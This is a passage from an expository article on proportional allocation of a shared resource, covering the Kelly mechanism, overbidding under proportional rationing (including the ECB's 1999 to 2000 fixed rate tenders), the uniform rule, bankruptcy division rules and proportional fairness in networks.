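# Proportional allocation of a divisible resource among self-interested agents: fairness and efficiency

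## What does it mean to share a resource in proportion to requests?

Proportional allocation divides a resource among claimants according to numbers they submit. Each claimant's share is its number divided by the sum of everyone's numbers. If one department asks for 20 hours on a shared computer and another asks for 40, they get a third and two thirds of the machine's time, however much time there is. The number may be a free request, a payment in money, or a quantity of tokens that have no other use. Economists and computer scientists have studied the rule since the 1970s, mostly to learn how much value is lost when claimants choose their numbers in their own interest, and whether the result is fair.

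### The manager's problem

A manager has one unit of a divisible resource, and n agents want it. An agent is any person, firm or program that acts in its own interest. The resource might be a manufacturer's short supply of a product that several retailers have ordered. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) lists similar problems in bandwidth in communication networks, task scheduling in cloud computing, energy in smart grids and shared transport.

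Agent i receives a share x_i of the resource, a fraction between 0 and 1. The valuation v_i(x_i) is what that share is worth to the agent, in money unless stated otherwise. The usual assumptions are that a share of zero is worth nothing, that a larger share is never worth less than a smaller one, and that the valuation is concave, meaning that each extra slice of the same size adds no more value than the one before it. For example, the first slice of bandwidth lets a user make a video call, while a later one only sharpens the picture.

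A manager who knew every agent's valuation could compute the best division. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, give two reasons why this is not possible. Valuations are private, so agents may misreport them, and each valuation is a whole function, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe exactly. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism solves the first problem by charging each agent the loss that its presence causes the others, which makes honest reporting every agent's best policy. But agents still have to send their entire functions. Johari (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in Market Mechanisms for Resource Allocation*, argues that a large network cannot reasonably carry such messages to all its scattered resources. This is why researchers are interested in rules under which each agent sends a single number.

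### The formula, and what a bid costs

Call the number b_i. It is a bid if it costs the agent something and a request if it does not. The rule is

x_i = b_i / (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n).

Only the relative sizes of the bids matter, so no share changes if every agent doubles its bid. An agent's share depends on its own bid and the total of the others' bids, so the agent doesn't need to know who bid what. If the others bid a total of 1, a bid of 1 gets half the resource, a bid of 2 gets two thirds, and a bid of 3 gets three quarters. A higher bid always gets a larger share, but each extra unit adds less than the one before, and no bid gets the whole resource while anyone else is bidding.

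If nobody bids, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and researchers handle this case differently. Feldman, Lai and Zhang, in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, leave the resource unallocated, while Ben Mazziane and colleagues require a small minimum bid from everyone. This choice can determine whether a stable outcome exists. Without a minimum bid, an agent who is the only one that wants a resource gets all of it for any positive bid, so it would like to make the smallest positive bid, but no such bid exists.

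The formula leaves open what b_i costs the agent who submits it, and most of the behaviour depends on that.

Suppose first that requests are free, as when retailers place orders with a manufacturer who cannot fill them all. An agent then cares only about v_i(x_i) and can get more by asking for more. Lariviere and Cachon (1999) show in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that this leads retailers to order more than they need under a broad class of rationing rules.

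Things change if each agent pays its bid in money. Its payoff is now

u_i = v_i(x_i) − b_i,

the value of the share minus the payment. This version is the Kelly mechanism, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly. The sum of the bids acts as the price p of the whole unit, and since b_i = p · x_i, all agents pay the same amount per unit received, which is what "uniform price" means. An agent who treats p as fixed when choosing a bid is a price taker. An agent who reckons with the fact that its own bid is part of p is a price anticipator.

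Agents may also bid from a fixed budget of tokens that are worth nothing outside the mechanism. They gain nothing by holding tokens back, so with a single resource they spend them all, and the budgets alone determine each agent's share. In an example from *Economic Models for Management of Resources in Grid Computing*, users who spend 2 and 4 tokens get one third and two thirds of the resource. Agents have a decision to make only when several resources are on offer and they must choose how to divide their tokens among them. *Tycoon* describes a working system of this type, in which users bid credits for processor cycles, memory and bandwidth on many host machines.

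The same two numbers, 2 and 4, give shares of one third and two thirds in every setting, but the setting determines whether the agent with the smaller share can gain by raising its number. If the numbers are free requests, that agent can raise its 2 to 8 and take two thirds until the other retaliates. If they are payments, the same increase costs 6 more, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values the extra third of the resource at more than 6. If they are entire token budgets, the agent cannot raise its number.

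Feldman and colleagues study a game in which agents with fixed budgets bid across many machines. They call it "qualitatively different" from earlier models, in which agents had unlimited money but lost utility by spending it. For instance, the fixed-budget game can have several equilibria. A theorem about proportional allocation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what agents give up when they bid.

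### Two agents and one unit

Take one unit and two agents. Agent 1 values a share x at x, and agent 2 values it at x/2. (Johari works through the same case with arbitrary slopes.) The yardstick for comparing divisions is social welfare, the sum of the agents' valuations of their shares:

SW = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + … + v_n(x_n).

Welfare does not include payments, because the manager receives whatever the agents pay. Every slice is worth twice as much to agent 1 as to agent 2, so the best division gives agent 1 everything, for a welfare of 1. An equal split yields 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

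The missing quarter counts as a loss, even though no capacity goes unused, because both agents would agree to a trade that recovers it. Starting from the equal split, agent 1 could buy agent 2's half for 0.3. Agent 2 would give up something it values at 0.25 and agent 1 would gain something it values at 0.5, so both would be better off. Johari proves more generally that if agents can pay one another freely, such a trade exists whenever a division doesn't maximise the sum of their values. Johari also notes that engineers often call an allocation efficient when no capacity is idle, and the equal split is efficient in that weaker sense.

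A well-known weakness of the sum is that it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is doubtful when agents differ in wealth, as Johari concedes. The problem is worse with tokens, because there may be no money in which to measure value. Feldman and colleagues put their users on a common scale by assuming that each values all the resources together at 1. Under the same assumption, agent 2's valuation here becomes x, the sum is 1 for every division, and the equal split wastes nothing. The figure of 0.75 therefore holds only if the valuations are amounts of money.

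Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, use a different measure for the token setting. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' valuations, (v_1 · v_2 · … · v_n)^(1/n), and rescaling one agent's valuation does not change which division is best. For the two agents here, the equal split has the highest possible Nash welfare, about 0.35, while giving everything to agent 1 results in a Nash welfare of zero.

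### Predicting the bids and scoring the result

To say what welfare a rule produces, one needs a prediction of the bids. The standard one is a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids b* from which no agent gains by changing its own bid alone:

u_i(b_i*, the others' b*) ≥ u_i(b_i, the others' b*) for every agent i and every possible b_i.

Johari mentions two long-standing complaints about this concept, that it does not explain how agents reach the equilibrium and that it seems to assume they know a great deal about one another. The second complaint has less force here than in most games, since an agent in these markets generally needs only the price and its own bid to check whether it is doing as well as it can.

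The guaranteed fraction of a rule is then the worst case over all equilibria and all valuations that the model allows:

guaranteed fraction = lowest value of (SW at equilibrium) / (highest possible SW).

Its inverse is the price of anarchy. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea for network routing as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou later gave it its current name. But Feldman and colleagues use the term for the fraction itself, which is at most 1, while Caragiannis and colleagues use it for the inverse, which is at least 1. The same theorem about the Kelly mechanism with price anticipators can therefore be reported as either 3/4 or 4/3.

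The theorem's 3/4 bound applies to all concave valuations, and it matches the 0.75 of the equal split above only by coincidence. The 0.75 was calculated for one particular pair of agents. If agent 2's valuation shrinks towards zero, an equal split between the two achieves only half of the possible welfare, and with n agents it may achieve as little as 1/n.

### Fairness, and the several meanings of "proportional"

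Two tests of fairness recur in this literature. An outcome is envy-free if no agent would prefer another's share, together with the other's payment, to its own. With p_i for the payment of agent i, the condition is

v_i(x_i) − p_i ≥ v_i(x_j) − p_j for all i and j.

The fair-share guarantee requires that each of the n agents get at least 1/n of its value for the whole resource, v_i(x_i) ≥ v_i(1)/n. When agents have different token budgets, Brânzei and colleagues replace 1/n with the agent's fraction of all the tokens.

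The two tests can give different results. In the example, the equal split without payments passes both, while giving everything to agent 1 for free fails both. If agent 1 instead pays 0.6 for the whole unit, agent 2 no longer envies it, because paying 0.6 for something it values at 0.5 would leave it worse off. But agent 2 still holds nothing, and the fair-share guarantee entitles it to a value of 0.25. Only the equal split satisfies that guarantee here, because each agent needs half the resource to reach half its value. Meeting the guarantee therefore reduces welfare to three quarters of the achievable maximum.

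Writers on fair division, including Brânzei and colleagues, call the fair-share guarantee "proportionality", which can confuse newcomers because proportional allocation does not ensure it. If agents 1 and 2 bid in the ratio 2 to 1, agent 2 receives a third of the resource. That third is worth 1/6 to agent 2, less than its fair share of 1/4.

Then there is proportional fairness, a criterion from network engineering. A division x meets it if switching to any other division y would bring percentage gains and losses that sum to zero or less:

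sum over i of (v_i(y_i) − v_i(x_i)) / v_i(x_i) ≤ 0.

With concave valuations, this criterion is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the valuations, and therefore to maximising Nash welfare. Kelly's name is attached to both this criterion and the bidding rule, which can cause confusion. On Kelly's reading list, the theoretical papers under the heading *Proportional Fairness* begin with the 1997 article that proposed the bidding rule.

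### Where the rule comes from

Several fields developed the formula separately. In economics, it came from efforts to describe trade among people large enough to move prices. Shapley (1974), in *Noncooperative General Exchange*, set one good aside as "trading money", let traders bid it for the other goods, and set each good's price by dividing the total bid for it by its total supply. Shapley and Shubik (1977), in *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment*, developed the model now known as the trading post. The token setting derives from this model, and Brânzei and colleagues show that the trading post's equilibria do well on Nash welfare.

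Gordon Tullock arrived at the same fraction in 1980 while studying lobbying. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates it with two political parties that spend G_1 and G_2 on advertising. Party 1 wins office with probability G_1/(G_1 + G_2), or one half if neither spends anything. In Tullock's contest the fraction is the probability of winning the whole prize, while in Kelly's mechanism it is the share of a divisible resource that an agent receives. The two are equivalent for an agent who values the resource linearly and cares only about the average payoff. Ben Mazziane and colleagues note that the Kelly mechanism with linear valuations is a Tullock contest.

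In 1997 Kelly proposed a way to charge for traffic on communication networks. Each user states how much it will pay per unit of time, the network sets a price for every link, and a user's data rate is proportional to its payment and inversely proportional to the price of the links on its route. On a single link this reduces to the formula above. Kelly showed that the scheme maximises total value if users are price takers. Johari and John Tsitsiklis then studied the case where users are not price takers.

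Economists who study charitable fundraising call this rule a raffle, and computer scientists who divide processor time call it proportional share. Brânzei and colleagues also give the name "Chinese auction", and point out that the trading post becomes an all-pay auction, in which losers pay as well as winners, when the tokens have value of their own.

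## What happens when a request costs nothing?

A retailer pays its supplier only for the goods it receives, and a bank pays interest only on the money it borrows, so the requests themselves are free. Such agents rarely want the whole resource, because a retailer that has to buy 90 units and can sell only 60 loses money on the rest. Each agent therefore has a need, the amount that suits it best, and is worse off the further its allocation is from that amount in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and a concave valuation minus a fixed price per unit typically has this shape. When requests add up to more than the supply, the common practice is proportional rationing, which cuts every request by the same percentage.

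### The first agent to exaggerate

Suppose a supplier has 120 units and three agents need 30, 60 and 90. The needs add up to 180, so if everyone asks honestly, each agent gets two thirds of its request. Agent 1 ends up 10 units short. If it asks for 50 instead of 30, the total rises to 200 and it gets 120 × 50/200 = 30, exactly its need, at the expense of the other two. They can respond in the same way. In general, an agent that needs d units out of a capacity C, when the others' requests add up to R, gets its need by asking for

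r = R · d / (C − d).

Here is what happens if the agents take turns using this formula.

| Who has just changed its request | Requests | Allotments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all honest) | 30, 60, 90 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Agent 1 | 50, 60, 90 | 30, 36, 54 |
| Agent 2 | 50, 140, 90 | 21.4, 60, 38.6 |
| Agent 3 | 50, 140, 570 | 7.9, 22.1, 90 |
| Agent 1 | 237, 140, 570 | 30, 17.7, 72.3 |

The requests never settle at a Nash equilibrium. The needs add up to 180 but the allotments can add up to at most 120, so at least one agent always gets less than it needs, and that agent can always get more by asking for more. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, point out that in such cases a retailer can justify any order above its need.

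A cap on requests restores an equilibrium. Say nobody may ask for more than 120. Agents 2 and 3 then both ask for 120 and are still short. Agent 1 stops at 80, because 80 out of 320 gets it 30 units and it has no use for more. The allotments are 30, 45 and 45. A cap of 1,200 would multiply all three requests by ten and leave the allotments as they are. So the agents who are short go to the cap, wherever it is, and the supplier can no longer tell a need of 60 from a need of 90. (If agents could resell surplus units at a profit, agent 1 would go to the cap as well, and each would get 40.)

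### The uniform rule

The supplier could have reached 30, 45 and 45 without any of this. Under the uniform rule, which has nothing to do with a uniform price, each agent gets the smaller of its request and a common ceiling λ:

allotment of agent i = min(r_i, λ), with λ chosen so that the allotments add up to C.

In the example, 30 + λ + λ = 120, so λ = 45. These allotments match those from the capped game because every agent in that game either gets its need or is at the cap, and agents at the cap get equal amounts. Each agent therefore gets the smaller of its need and some common amount.

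Overstating a need does not help under the uniform rule. Agent 3 gets 45 whether it asks for 90 or 9,000, because a request above the ceiling does not change the ceiling. Agent 1 already gets what it wants, and if it asked for 50 it would get 40, which is more than it wants. Understating a need does not help either. Agent 2 wants more than 45, but if it asked for 40 it would get only 40.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that no other rule has this property together with two further ones. His three requirements are:

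- Strategy-proofness: no agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report.
- Efficiency: in a shortage nobody gets more than its need, and in a surplus nobody gets less.
- Anonymity: the outcome depends on what agents report and not on who they are.

The surplus case matters when agents are dividing a chore, or when the whole amount must be allocated. In this case, the uniform rule replaces the ceiling with a common floor, and each agent gets the larger of its need and the floor.

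Sprumont's proof starts with a single agent and holds the others' reports fixed. Under an efficient and strategy-proof rule, those reports determine a lower and an upper limit, and the agent gets the amount between them that is closest to its need. In the example, agent 1 can get anything from 0 to 40, so it gets the 30 it needs, while agent 2 can get anything from 0 to 45 and gets 45. Anonymity means that the same formula must set the limits for every agent. Because the allotments must also add up to the total, only one formula is possible. One can derive it step by step from the case where all n agents want everything and each must get 1/n.

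Each of the three requirements is necessary. Equal division, 40 each, is anonymous and strategy-proof but not efficient, because it gives agent 1 ten units it doesn't want. Serving agents in a fixed order is efficient and strategy-proof but not anonymous, because agent 3 gets 30 if it comes last and 90 if it comes first. Proportional rationing is efficient and anonymous but not strategy-proof. Sprumont also shows that replacing anonymity with envy-freeness gives the same rule.

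### What the uniform rule gives up

Efficiency in Sprumont's sense is a weak requirement. It rules out giving an agent more than it needs in a shortage, but doesn't determine which of two agents with unmet needs should get the next unit. The two agents who value a share x at x and x/2 both want the whole unit, so the uniform rule and proportional rationing with a cap both split it equally, for a welfare of 0.75 out of a possible 1. A request shows how much an agent wants, but not how much the agent values it. Lariviere and Cachon prove a general version of this for supply chains in *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, showing that no rule that induces retailers to order their true needs maximises the retailers' total profit.

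The uniform rule also disadvantages agents with large needs. Agent 1 gets everything it asked for, while agent 3 gets half of what it asked for. If agent 3 is a retailer with three times as many customers as agent 1, it is not obvious why its customers should bear the shortage. It could also get more by posing as two smaller retailers.

Analyses that treat capacity as fixed can miss a third drawback. Lariviere and Cachon show that a supplier may choose to build more capacity under a rule that retailers can manipulate than under one that leads them to report their needs truthfully. A supplier that switches to the uniform rule may therefore learn retailers' true needs but build less capacity to meet them.

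### The European Central Bank's tenders

The European Central Bank (ECB) used proportional rationing almost every week from January 1999 to June 2000. It announced an interest rate, and banks stated how much they wanted to borrow at that rate, usually for two weeks. If the total requested exceeded what the ECB intended to lend, every bank got the same percentage of its request. Central bankers call these requests bids and the procedure a fixed rate tender. According to the ECB's *Bidding behaviour of counterparties in the Eurosystem's regular open market operations* (2001), there were 76 such tenders, with an average of €69 billion lent in each.

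By 14 March 2000, banks' requests in a single tender had reached €4,166 billion. Allotment ratios in that month's tenders ranged from 2.04% to 3.13%, the ECB reported at the time. The ratio fell below 1% on 30 May, and a week later banks requested €8,491 billion, over a hundred times what the banking system needed.

Banks had to put up collateral for the loans they received, but not for the amounts they requested. They could therefore exaggerate their requests without putting up collateral for the full amount, though this carried some risk. Over about a month in early 2000, the allotment ratio varied between 2.06% and 6.37%. A bank that expected the lower ratio but got the higher one would have received about three times the loan it planned for, and might not have had enough collateral.

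Some banks raised their requests far more than others. The ECB found that the three largest bidders of June 1999 had raised their requests by a factor of just under four by May 2000. The three largest bidders of May 2000 had raised theirs by a factor of 31, and none of them had been among the top 30 a year earlier. Their share of the money had therefore grown about eightfold relative to that of the first three. Their need for cash is unlikely to have grown in the same proportion. Still, the ten largest bidders received 27% of the total on average, so lending did not become concentrated in a few banks.

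On 8 June 2000 the ECB's Governing Council gave up the format. From the end of that month banks had to state an interest rate of at least 4.25% with each amount they requested, and the ECB filled the requests with the highest rates first. The ECB's *Switch to variable rate tenders in main refinancing operations* (2000) describes the change as a response to severe overbidding. Total requests fell at once to about 2.5 times the amount lent, and to about 1.5 times by mid-2001.

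Nautz and Oechssler, in *The repo auctions of the European Central Bank and the vanishing quota*, blame the rationing rule for this. They model the tender as a game without an equilibrium, in which banks respond to each round of rationing by asking for more, much like the three agents above. The ECB puts more weight on interest rates. For most of the period from mid-1999, banks expected rates to rise, so market rates stood above the tender rate and it was cheaper to borrow from the ECB. Events in April 1999 support this view. Banks then expected a rate cut, market rates fell below the tender rate, and requests came to only €67 billion when the system needed about €96 billion.

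The two accounts are compatible, since expectations can create the shortage and the rationing rule can then make bids escalate. In *Overbidding in fixed rate tenders*, Nautz and Oechssler (2003) compared several explanations using data from the ECB and Germany's Bundesbank, and found that none was sufficient alone. They concluded that removing rate expectations would not end overbidding if the rationing rule stayed the same. The 2000 reform can't show how much each contributed, because it simultaneously let the interest rate adjust and dropped proportional rationing for most bids.

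The simple theory also doesn't easily explain why many central banks have used fixed rate tenders for years without such trouble. *Equilibrium and Inefficiency in Fixed Rate Tenders* (Ewerhart, Cassola and Valla, 2005) offers an explanation. In its model, each bank knows its own need but not the others'. If the others turn out to need little, a bank that has exaggerated ends up with too much money. This risk can hold requests down, and an equilibrium exists if there is some chance of ample supply and expected demand does not exceed supply by much. Banks still exaggerate in this equilibrium, but only up to a limit.

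The outcome is inefficient. A bank would raise its request if it were sure of getting too little and lower it if it were sure of getting too much, so in equilibrium it must face some risk of each. Whenever it gets too much during a shortage, it holds money that would be worth more to another bank. Ewerhart and colleagues expect the loss to be small in calm markets. They also conclude that a central bank using this format may do better to publish less about the state of demand, because no equilibrium exists when banks are certain of a shortage.

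### Inflated orders in supply chains

Manufacturers face the same problem when a product is scarce. Retailers who expect a shortage order more than they need, which leads the manufacturer to overestimate demand, and then cancel orders when supply recovers. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) called this the rationing game and listed it among the causes of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, increasingly so up the supply chain from shops to factories.

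A supplier that receives inflated orders may expand its capacity to meet them. *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* reports an experiment in which participants played the supplier and decided how much to invest in capacity. Inflated orders led them to build too much and run up backlogs and costs, so they did poorly compared with the best possible policy.

Some suppliers ration scarce goods without relying on orders. Car manufacturers commonly use "turn-and-earn", which allocates scarce models according to each dealer's past sales. Cachon and Lariviere (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, note that dealers can influence this measure too, since their current sales affect their future allocations. But a dealer who discounts cars in a slow month to improve its record gives up some profit on each one, whereas inflating an order costs it nothing.

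### Do people inflate as much as theory predicts?

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012), participants played for real money as two retailers sharing one supplier under proportional rationing. They ordered more than they needed, but exaggerated substantially less than Nash equilibrium predicts. A quantal response equilibrium fitted better. In this model, people choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best, and they expect the same of others. Very large orders are then less attractive, because the rival might order modestly and the retailer could be left with goods it can't sell. Participants moved closer to the Nash prediction with practice, though Chen and colleagues doubt that they would ever have reached it.

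People also exaggerate when theory predicts they will not. Chen and Zhao (2015), in *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, found that Nash theory also overstates how honest retailers are when demand is uncertain. The equilibrium is therefore not an upper limit on exaggeration.

Funaki, Shino and Uto (2019), in *Vulnerability of Fixed-Rate Funds-Supplying Operations to Overbidding*, tested the central bank version on 60 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Groups of five shared 2,000 units over 34 rounds, and each player could request up to 2,000. A player earned 500 points for receiving exactly what it needed and lost one point for each unit above or below. Each player initially needed 100 units, so there was enough for everyone, and requesting one's true need was an equilibrium. But average requests in the first round were 263 in one session and 468 in the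 other. The overbidding stopped within a few rounds, and by round 7, when each player needed 400, average requests were 369 and 393.

Then needs rose to 500 each, 2,500 in total, and the only equilibrium was for everyone to ask for the full 2,000. Requests rose sharply in some groups, but players did not jump to the cap. Over the next three rounds, their requests were on average 9% (first session) and 6% (second session) below the best reply to the others' requests in the previous round. If all five players start with an honest request of 500, successive best replies are 667, 889, 1,185 and 1,580, and reach the cap only on the fifth step. Three rounds are too few to tell whether players would have reached the cap, and Funaki and colleagues call their conclusions on this point weak.

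From round 11, the payoffs changed so that, in most rounds, a player earned the full 500 points if the amount it received was within a certain distance of its need. Requests were then about 20% below the best reply for a player without such a margin. The change imitates conditions in Japan, where requests did not explode after the central bank introduced fixed rate tenders in 2009. Money was so cheap there that a bank lost little by getting somewhat too much or too little.

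The number of rounds probably explains much of the gap between the laboratory results and the ECB's auctions. In an experiment on the ECB's procedure, Ehrhart (2000, *European Central Bank Operations*) found that it can lead participants to keep raising their bids from one auction to the next. The banks bid in 76 rounds and had much more money at stake than the students.

The number of retailers also affects how much each one orders. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* models retailers who think different numbers of steps ahead, and predicts larger orders when there are fewer retailers or less capacity. A simple calculation also gives larger orders with fewer retailers, at least if capacity per retailer stays the same. For example, each retailer might need 60 units when capacity is 40 units per retailer. If the others order only what they need, a retailer has to order 120 units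 to get 60 in a group of three, but 180 in a pair.

### When somebody can check the claims

All these troubles arise because agents can request any amount. A creditor of a bankrupt company cannot, because it has to prove its claim with a contract or an unpaid invoice. Suppose the three agents are creditors with proven claims of 30, 60 and 90 against an estate of 120. Proportional division pays each two thirds of its claim, and no creditor can get more by inflating its claim. Bankruptcy law generally treats creditors of the same rank this way. The rule is attractive because it pays the same amount on each dollar of debt, whoever holds it, so creditors gain nothing by splitting or merging claims.

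The literature on bankruptcy problems has several standard alternatives to proportional division. Constrained equal awards gives every creditor the same amount, except that no creditor gets more than its claim. This is the same formula as the uniform rule, with claims in place of requests. Constrained equal losses makes every creditor lose the same amount, except that no creditor loses more than its claim.

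The Talmud rule combines constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses. If the estate is at most half the total claims, the rule applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim. If the estate is larger, every creditor gets half its claim, and the rule divides the rest of the estate by applying constrained equal losses to the remaining half-claims. Aumann and Maschler (1985) showed that this rule reproduces puzzling numbers in the Talmud for three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. The creditors get equal amounts from an estate of 100; 50, 75 and 75 from an estate of 200; and proportional amounts from an estate of 300.

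| Rule | Claim of 30 | Claim of 60 | Claim of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Constrained equal awards | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Constrained equal losses | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Talmud rule | 15 | 37.5 | 67.5 |

The Talmud rule is easiest to understand with two creditors. Creditors 1 and 2 receive 52.5 between them. Creditor 1 claims only 30, so it concedes the other 22.5 to creditor 2. Creditor 2 claims the full amount, so it concedes nothing. They split the contested 30 equally, so creditor 1 gets 15 and creditor 2 gets 37.5. The same calculation works for every other pair.

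The best rule depends on whom one wants to protect. Constrained equal awards suits cases where small creditors are households that cannot absorb a loss, while constrained equal losses favours those who lent the most. Proportional division favours neither group, which makes it a reasonable default among commercial lenders, but the argument for it depends on how well claims are checked. If a creditor can invent invoices, or a department can pad its "documented" requirements, claims are no different from unverified requests, and the first agent to ask for 50 will get its 30.

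## How does the Kelly mechanism work when no agent can move the price?

The manager cannot check agents' claims about how much they value the resource, so the Kelly mechanism charges each agent its bid, which makes exaggerating cost money. Kelly proved that if every agent takes the price as given and bids what is best for itself, the resulting division has the highest social welfare, even though the manager never learns anyone's valuation.

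### From payments to shares

Each agent i submits a bid b_i, which is the amount it will pay. If the manager has C units to divide, the price per unit is p = (b_1 + … + b_n)/C, and each agent receives b_i/p units. For example, if two agents bid 3 and 1 for 8 units, the price is 0.5 and the agents get 6 and 2 units. Johari and Tsitsiklis, in *A Game Theoretic View of Efficiency Loss in Resource Allocation*, interpret a bid as a demand curve. An agent that bids b_i offers to buy b_i/p units at any price p, and the manager picks the price at which these demands add up to the capacity.

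A price taker treats p as fixed and chooses b_i to maximise v_i(b_i/p) − b_i. One more dollar buys 1/p more of the resource, which is worth v_i'(x_i)/p to the agent. Here v_i' is the slope of the valuation, the value per unit of a small extra slice. The agent gains by bidding more if the slope is above p, and by bidding less if it is below. Its best bid therefore satisfies

v_i'(x_i) = p if it bids something, and v_i'(0) ≤ p if it bids nothing.

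In a price-taking equilibrium, which economists call a competitive equilibrium, this condition holds for every agent at the price that the bids themselves produce.

In the example where two agents value a share x at x and x/2, the slopes are 1 and 1/2 at every share. At any price below 1, agent 1 would want to buy without limit, and at any price above 1, nobody would buy. The price must therefore be 1, with agent 1 bidding 1 and agent 2 bidding nothing. Agent 1 gets the whole unit, so welfare is 1, the highest possible. Agent 1 pays everything the unit is worth to it, so both agents have a payoff of zero.

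The allocation is all-or-nothing here because the valuations are linear. Suppose instead that agent 1 values a share x at 2x − x² and agent 2 values it half as much. The slopes are then 2 − 2x_1 and 1 − x_2, which are equal when agent 1 has two thirds of the unit and agent 2 has one third. Both slopes are 2/3 at that point, so the price is 2/3 and the bids are 4/9 and 2/9. Welfare is about 1.17, compared with 1.125 for an equal split and 1 if agent 1 gets everything.

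### Why one number is enough

When a division maximises welfare, moving a small slice from one agent to another cannot raise the total. The valuations of all agents who hold something must therefore have the same slope, say λ, and the valuations of those who hold nothing must have a slope of at most λ. These are the price takers' conditions with λ in place of p. Since the valuations are concave, any division that meets these conditions maximises welfare, and so every price-taking equilibrium does.

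Conversely, Johari starts from a best division, sets the price equal to λ and lets each agent bid λ · x_i. No price taker then wants to change its bid, so an equilibrium always exists. The equilibrium's efficiency is a special case of the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which says that competitive markets allocate goods efficiently.

The manager does not need the full valuations because only the slope of each agent's valuation at its share matters at the best division, and the agent's bid divided by its share equals that slope. Each bid is a single number, but an agent needs to know the price to choose it, and the price depends on everyone's bids. Agents may therefore have to bid several times before the bids settle.

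The result also depends on concave valuations. Johari notes that these are unrealistic for telephone calls, because a call is useless below some minimum data rate and gains nothing above it. Suppose two agents each need 0.6 of a link for a call. At any price, each wants either 0.6 or nothing, so their demands add up to 0, 0.6 or 1.2. They never add up to 1, so no price-taking equilibrium exists.

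### Splitting the problem in three

Kelly's 1997 article, *Charging and rate control for elastic traffic*, applied this reasoning to a network of many links. An agent's x_i is now its data rate, and it pays for every link on its route. Kelly split the task into three problems:

- The system problem is to choose the rates that maximise the sum of the valuations without exceeding any link's capacity. Nobody has the information to solve it directly.
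- The user problem is to choose the payment that maximises v_i(b_i/p_i) − b_i, where p_i is the price per unit along agent i's route. The agent needs only this price and its own valuation.
- The network problem is to choose the rates that maximise the sum of b_i · log x_i within the capacities. The network needs only the payments and its own capacities.

Kelly showed that some set of payments, prices and rates solves all the user problems and the network problem at once, and that these rates also solve the system problem.

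The slope of b_i · log x_i is b_i/x_i, which is the price agent i pays per unit. A price taker has already set its bid so that this price equals v_i'(x_i). So although the network's made-up valuation for each agent may be wrong almost everywhere, it has the right slope at the solution. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) describes this decomposition as the rationale for Kelly's fairness criterion.

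On a single link, solving the network problem gives the proportional rule. At the solution, b_i/x_i must be the same for every agent, since otherwise moving capacity to an agent with a higher ratio would raise the sum. If p is this common ratio, then x_i = b_i/p, and because the shares add up to 1, p is the sum of the bids.

### Proportional fairness on two links

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, used proportional fairness to characterise the outcome on a whole network. They applied the criterion to the rates themselves, whereas the definition given earlier compares valuations. (The two coincide if each valuation is a fixed multiple of the rate.) In the weighted version, rates x are proportionally fair if every other feasible set of rates y satisfies

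sum over i of b_i · (y_i − x_i)/x_i ≤ 0.

An agent who pays 2 therefore counts as much as two agents who pay 1 each. Rates that meet this condition are the ones that solve the network problem.

Suppose there are two links, A and B, each with a capacity of 1. Agent 1 sends data across both links, agent 2 uses only A, and agent 3 uses only B. Agent 1's rate is its payment divided by the sum of the two link prices. The rate of each other agent is its payment divided by the price of the link it uses.

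| Payments of agents 1, 2, 3 | Prices of links A, B | Rates of agents 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.33, 2.67 | 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 |

When all three pay the same, agent 1 gets half the rate of the others because each unit it sends takes up capacity on two links. To match their rate, it has to pay twice as much as each of them. In the last row, agent 3 doubles its payment and takes capacity from agent 1 on link B. This frees capacity on link A, so agent 2 also gets a higher rate without paying more.

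Equal rates of 1/2 are not proportionally fair when everyone pays 1. Moving from them to the rates in the first row lowers agent 1's rate by a third and raises each of the others' by a third, so the percentage changes add up to +33%.

Two other criteria give different answers. Maximising total traffic would shut agent 1 out and give the other two a rate of 1 each. Max-min fairness, which gives absolute priority to the smallest rate, would give everyone 1/2. *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control* (Kelly, 2003) places all three criteria in a family due to Mo and Walrand, in which a parameter α sets how strongly the criterion favours small flows. Maximising total traffic corresponds to α near 0, proportional fairness to α = 1, and max-min fairness to very large α. A weight can be read as a payment only when α = 1, because only then are the weights proportional to the agents'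 shares of the scarce resources, measured at the links' prices.

### Reaching the allocation through congestion signals

No central computer has to solve the network problem. In a scheme that Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* describes, each link marks a fraction of the packets passing through it, and the fraction rises with the load. The marks tell senders that the link is getting congested. Each sender then adjusts its rate according to

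rate of change of x_i = κ · (b_i − x_i · λ_i),

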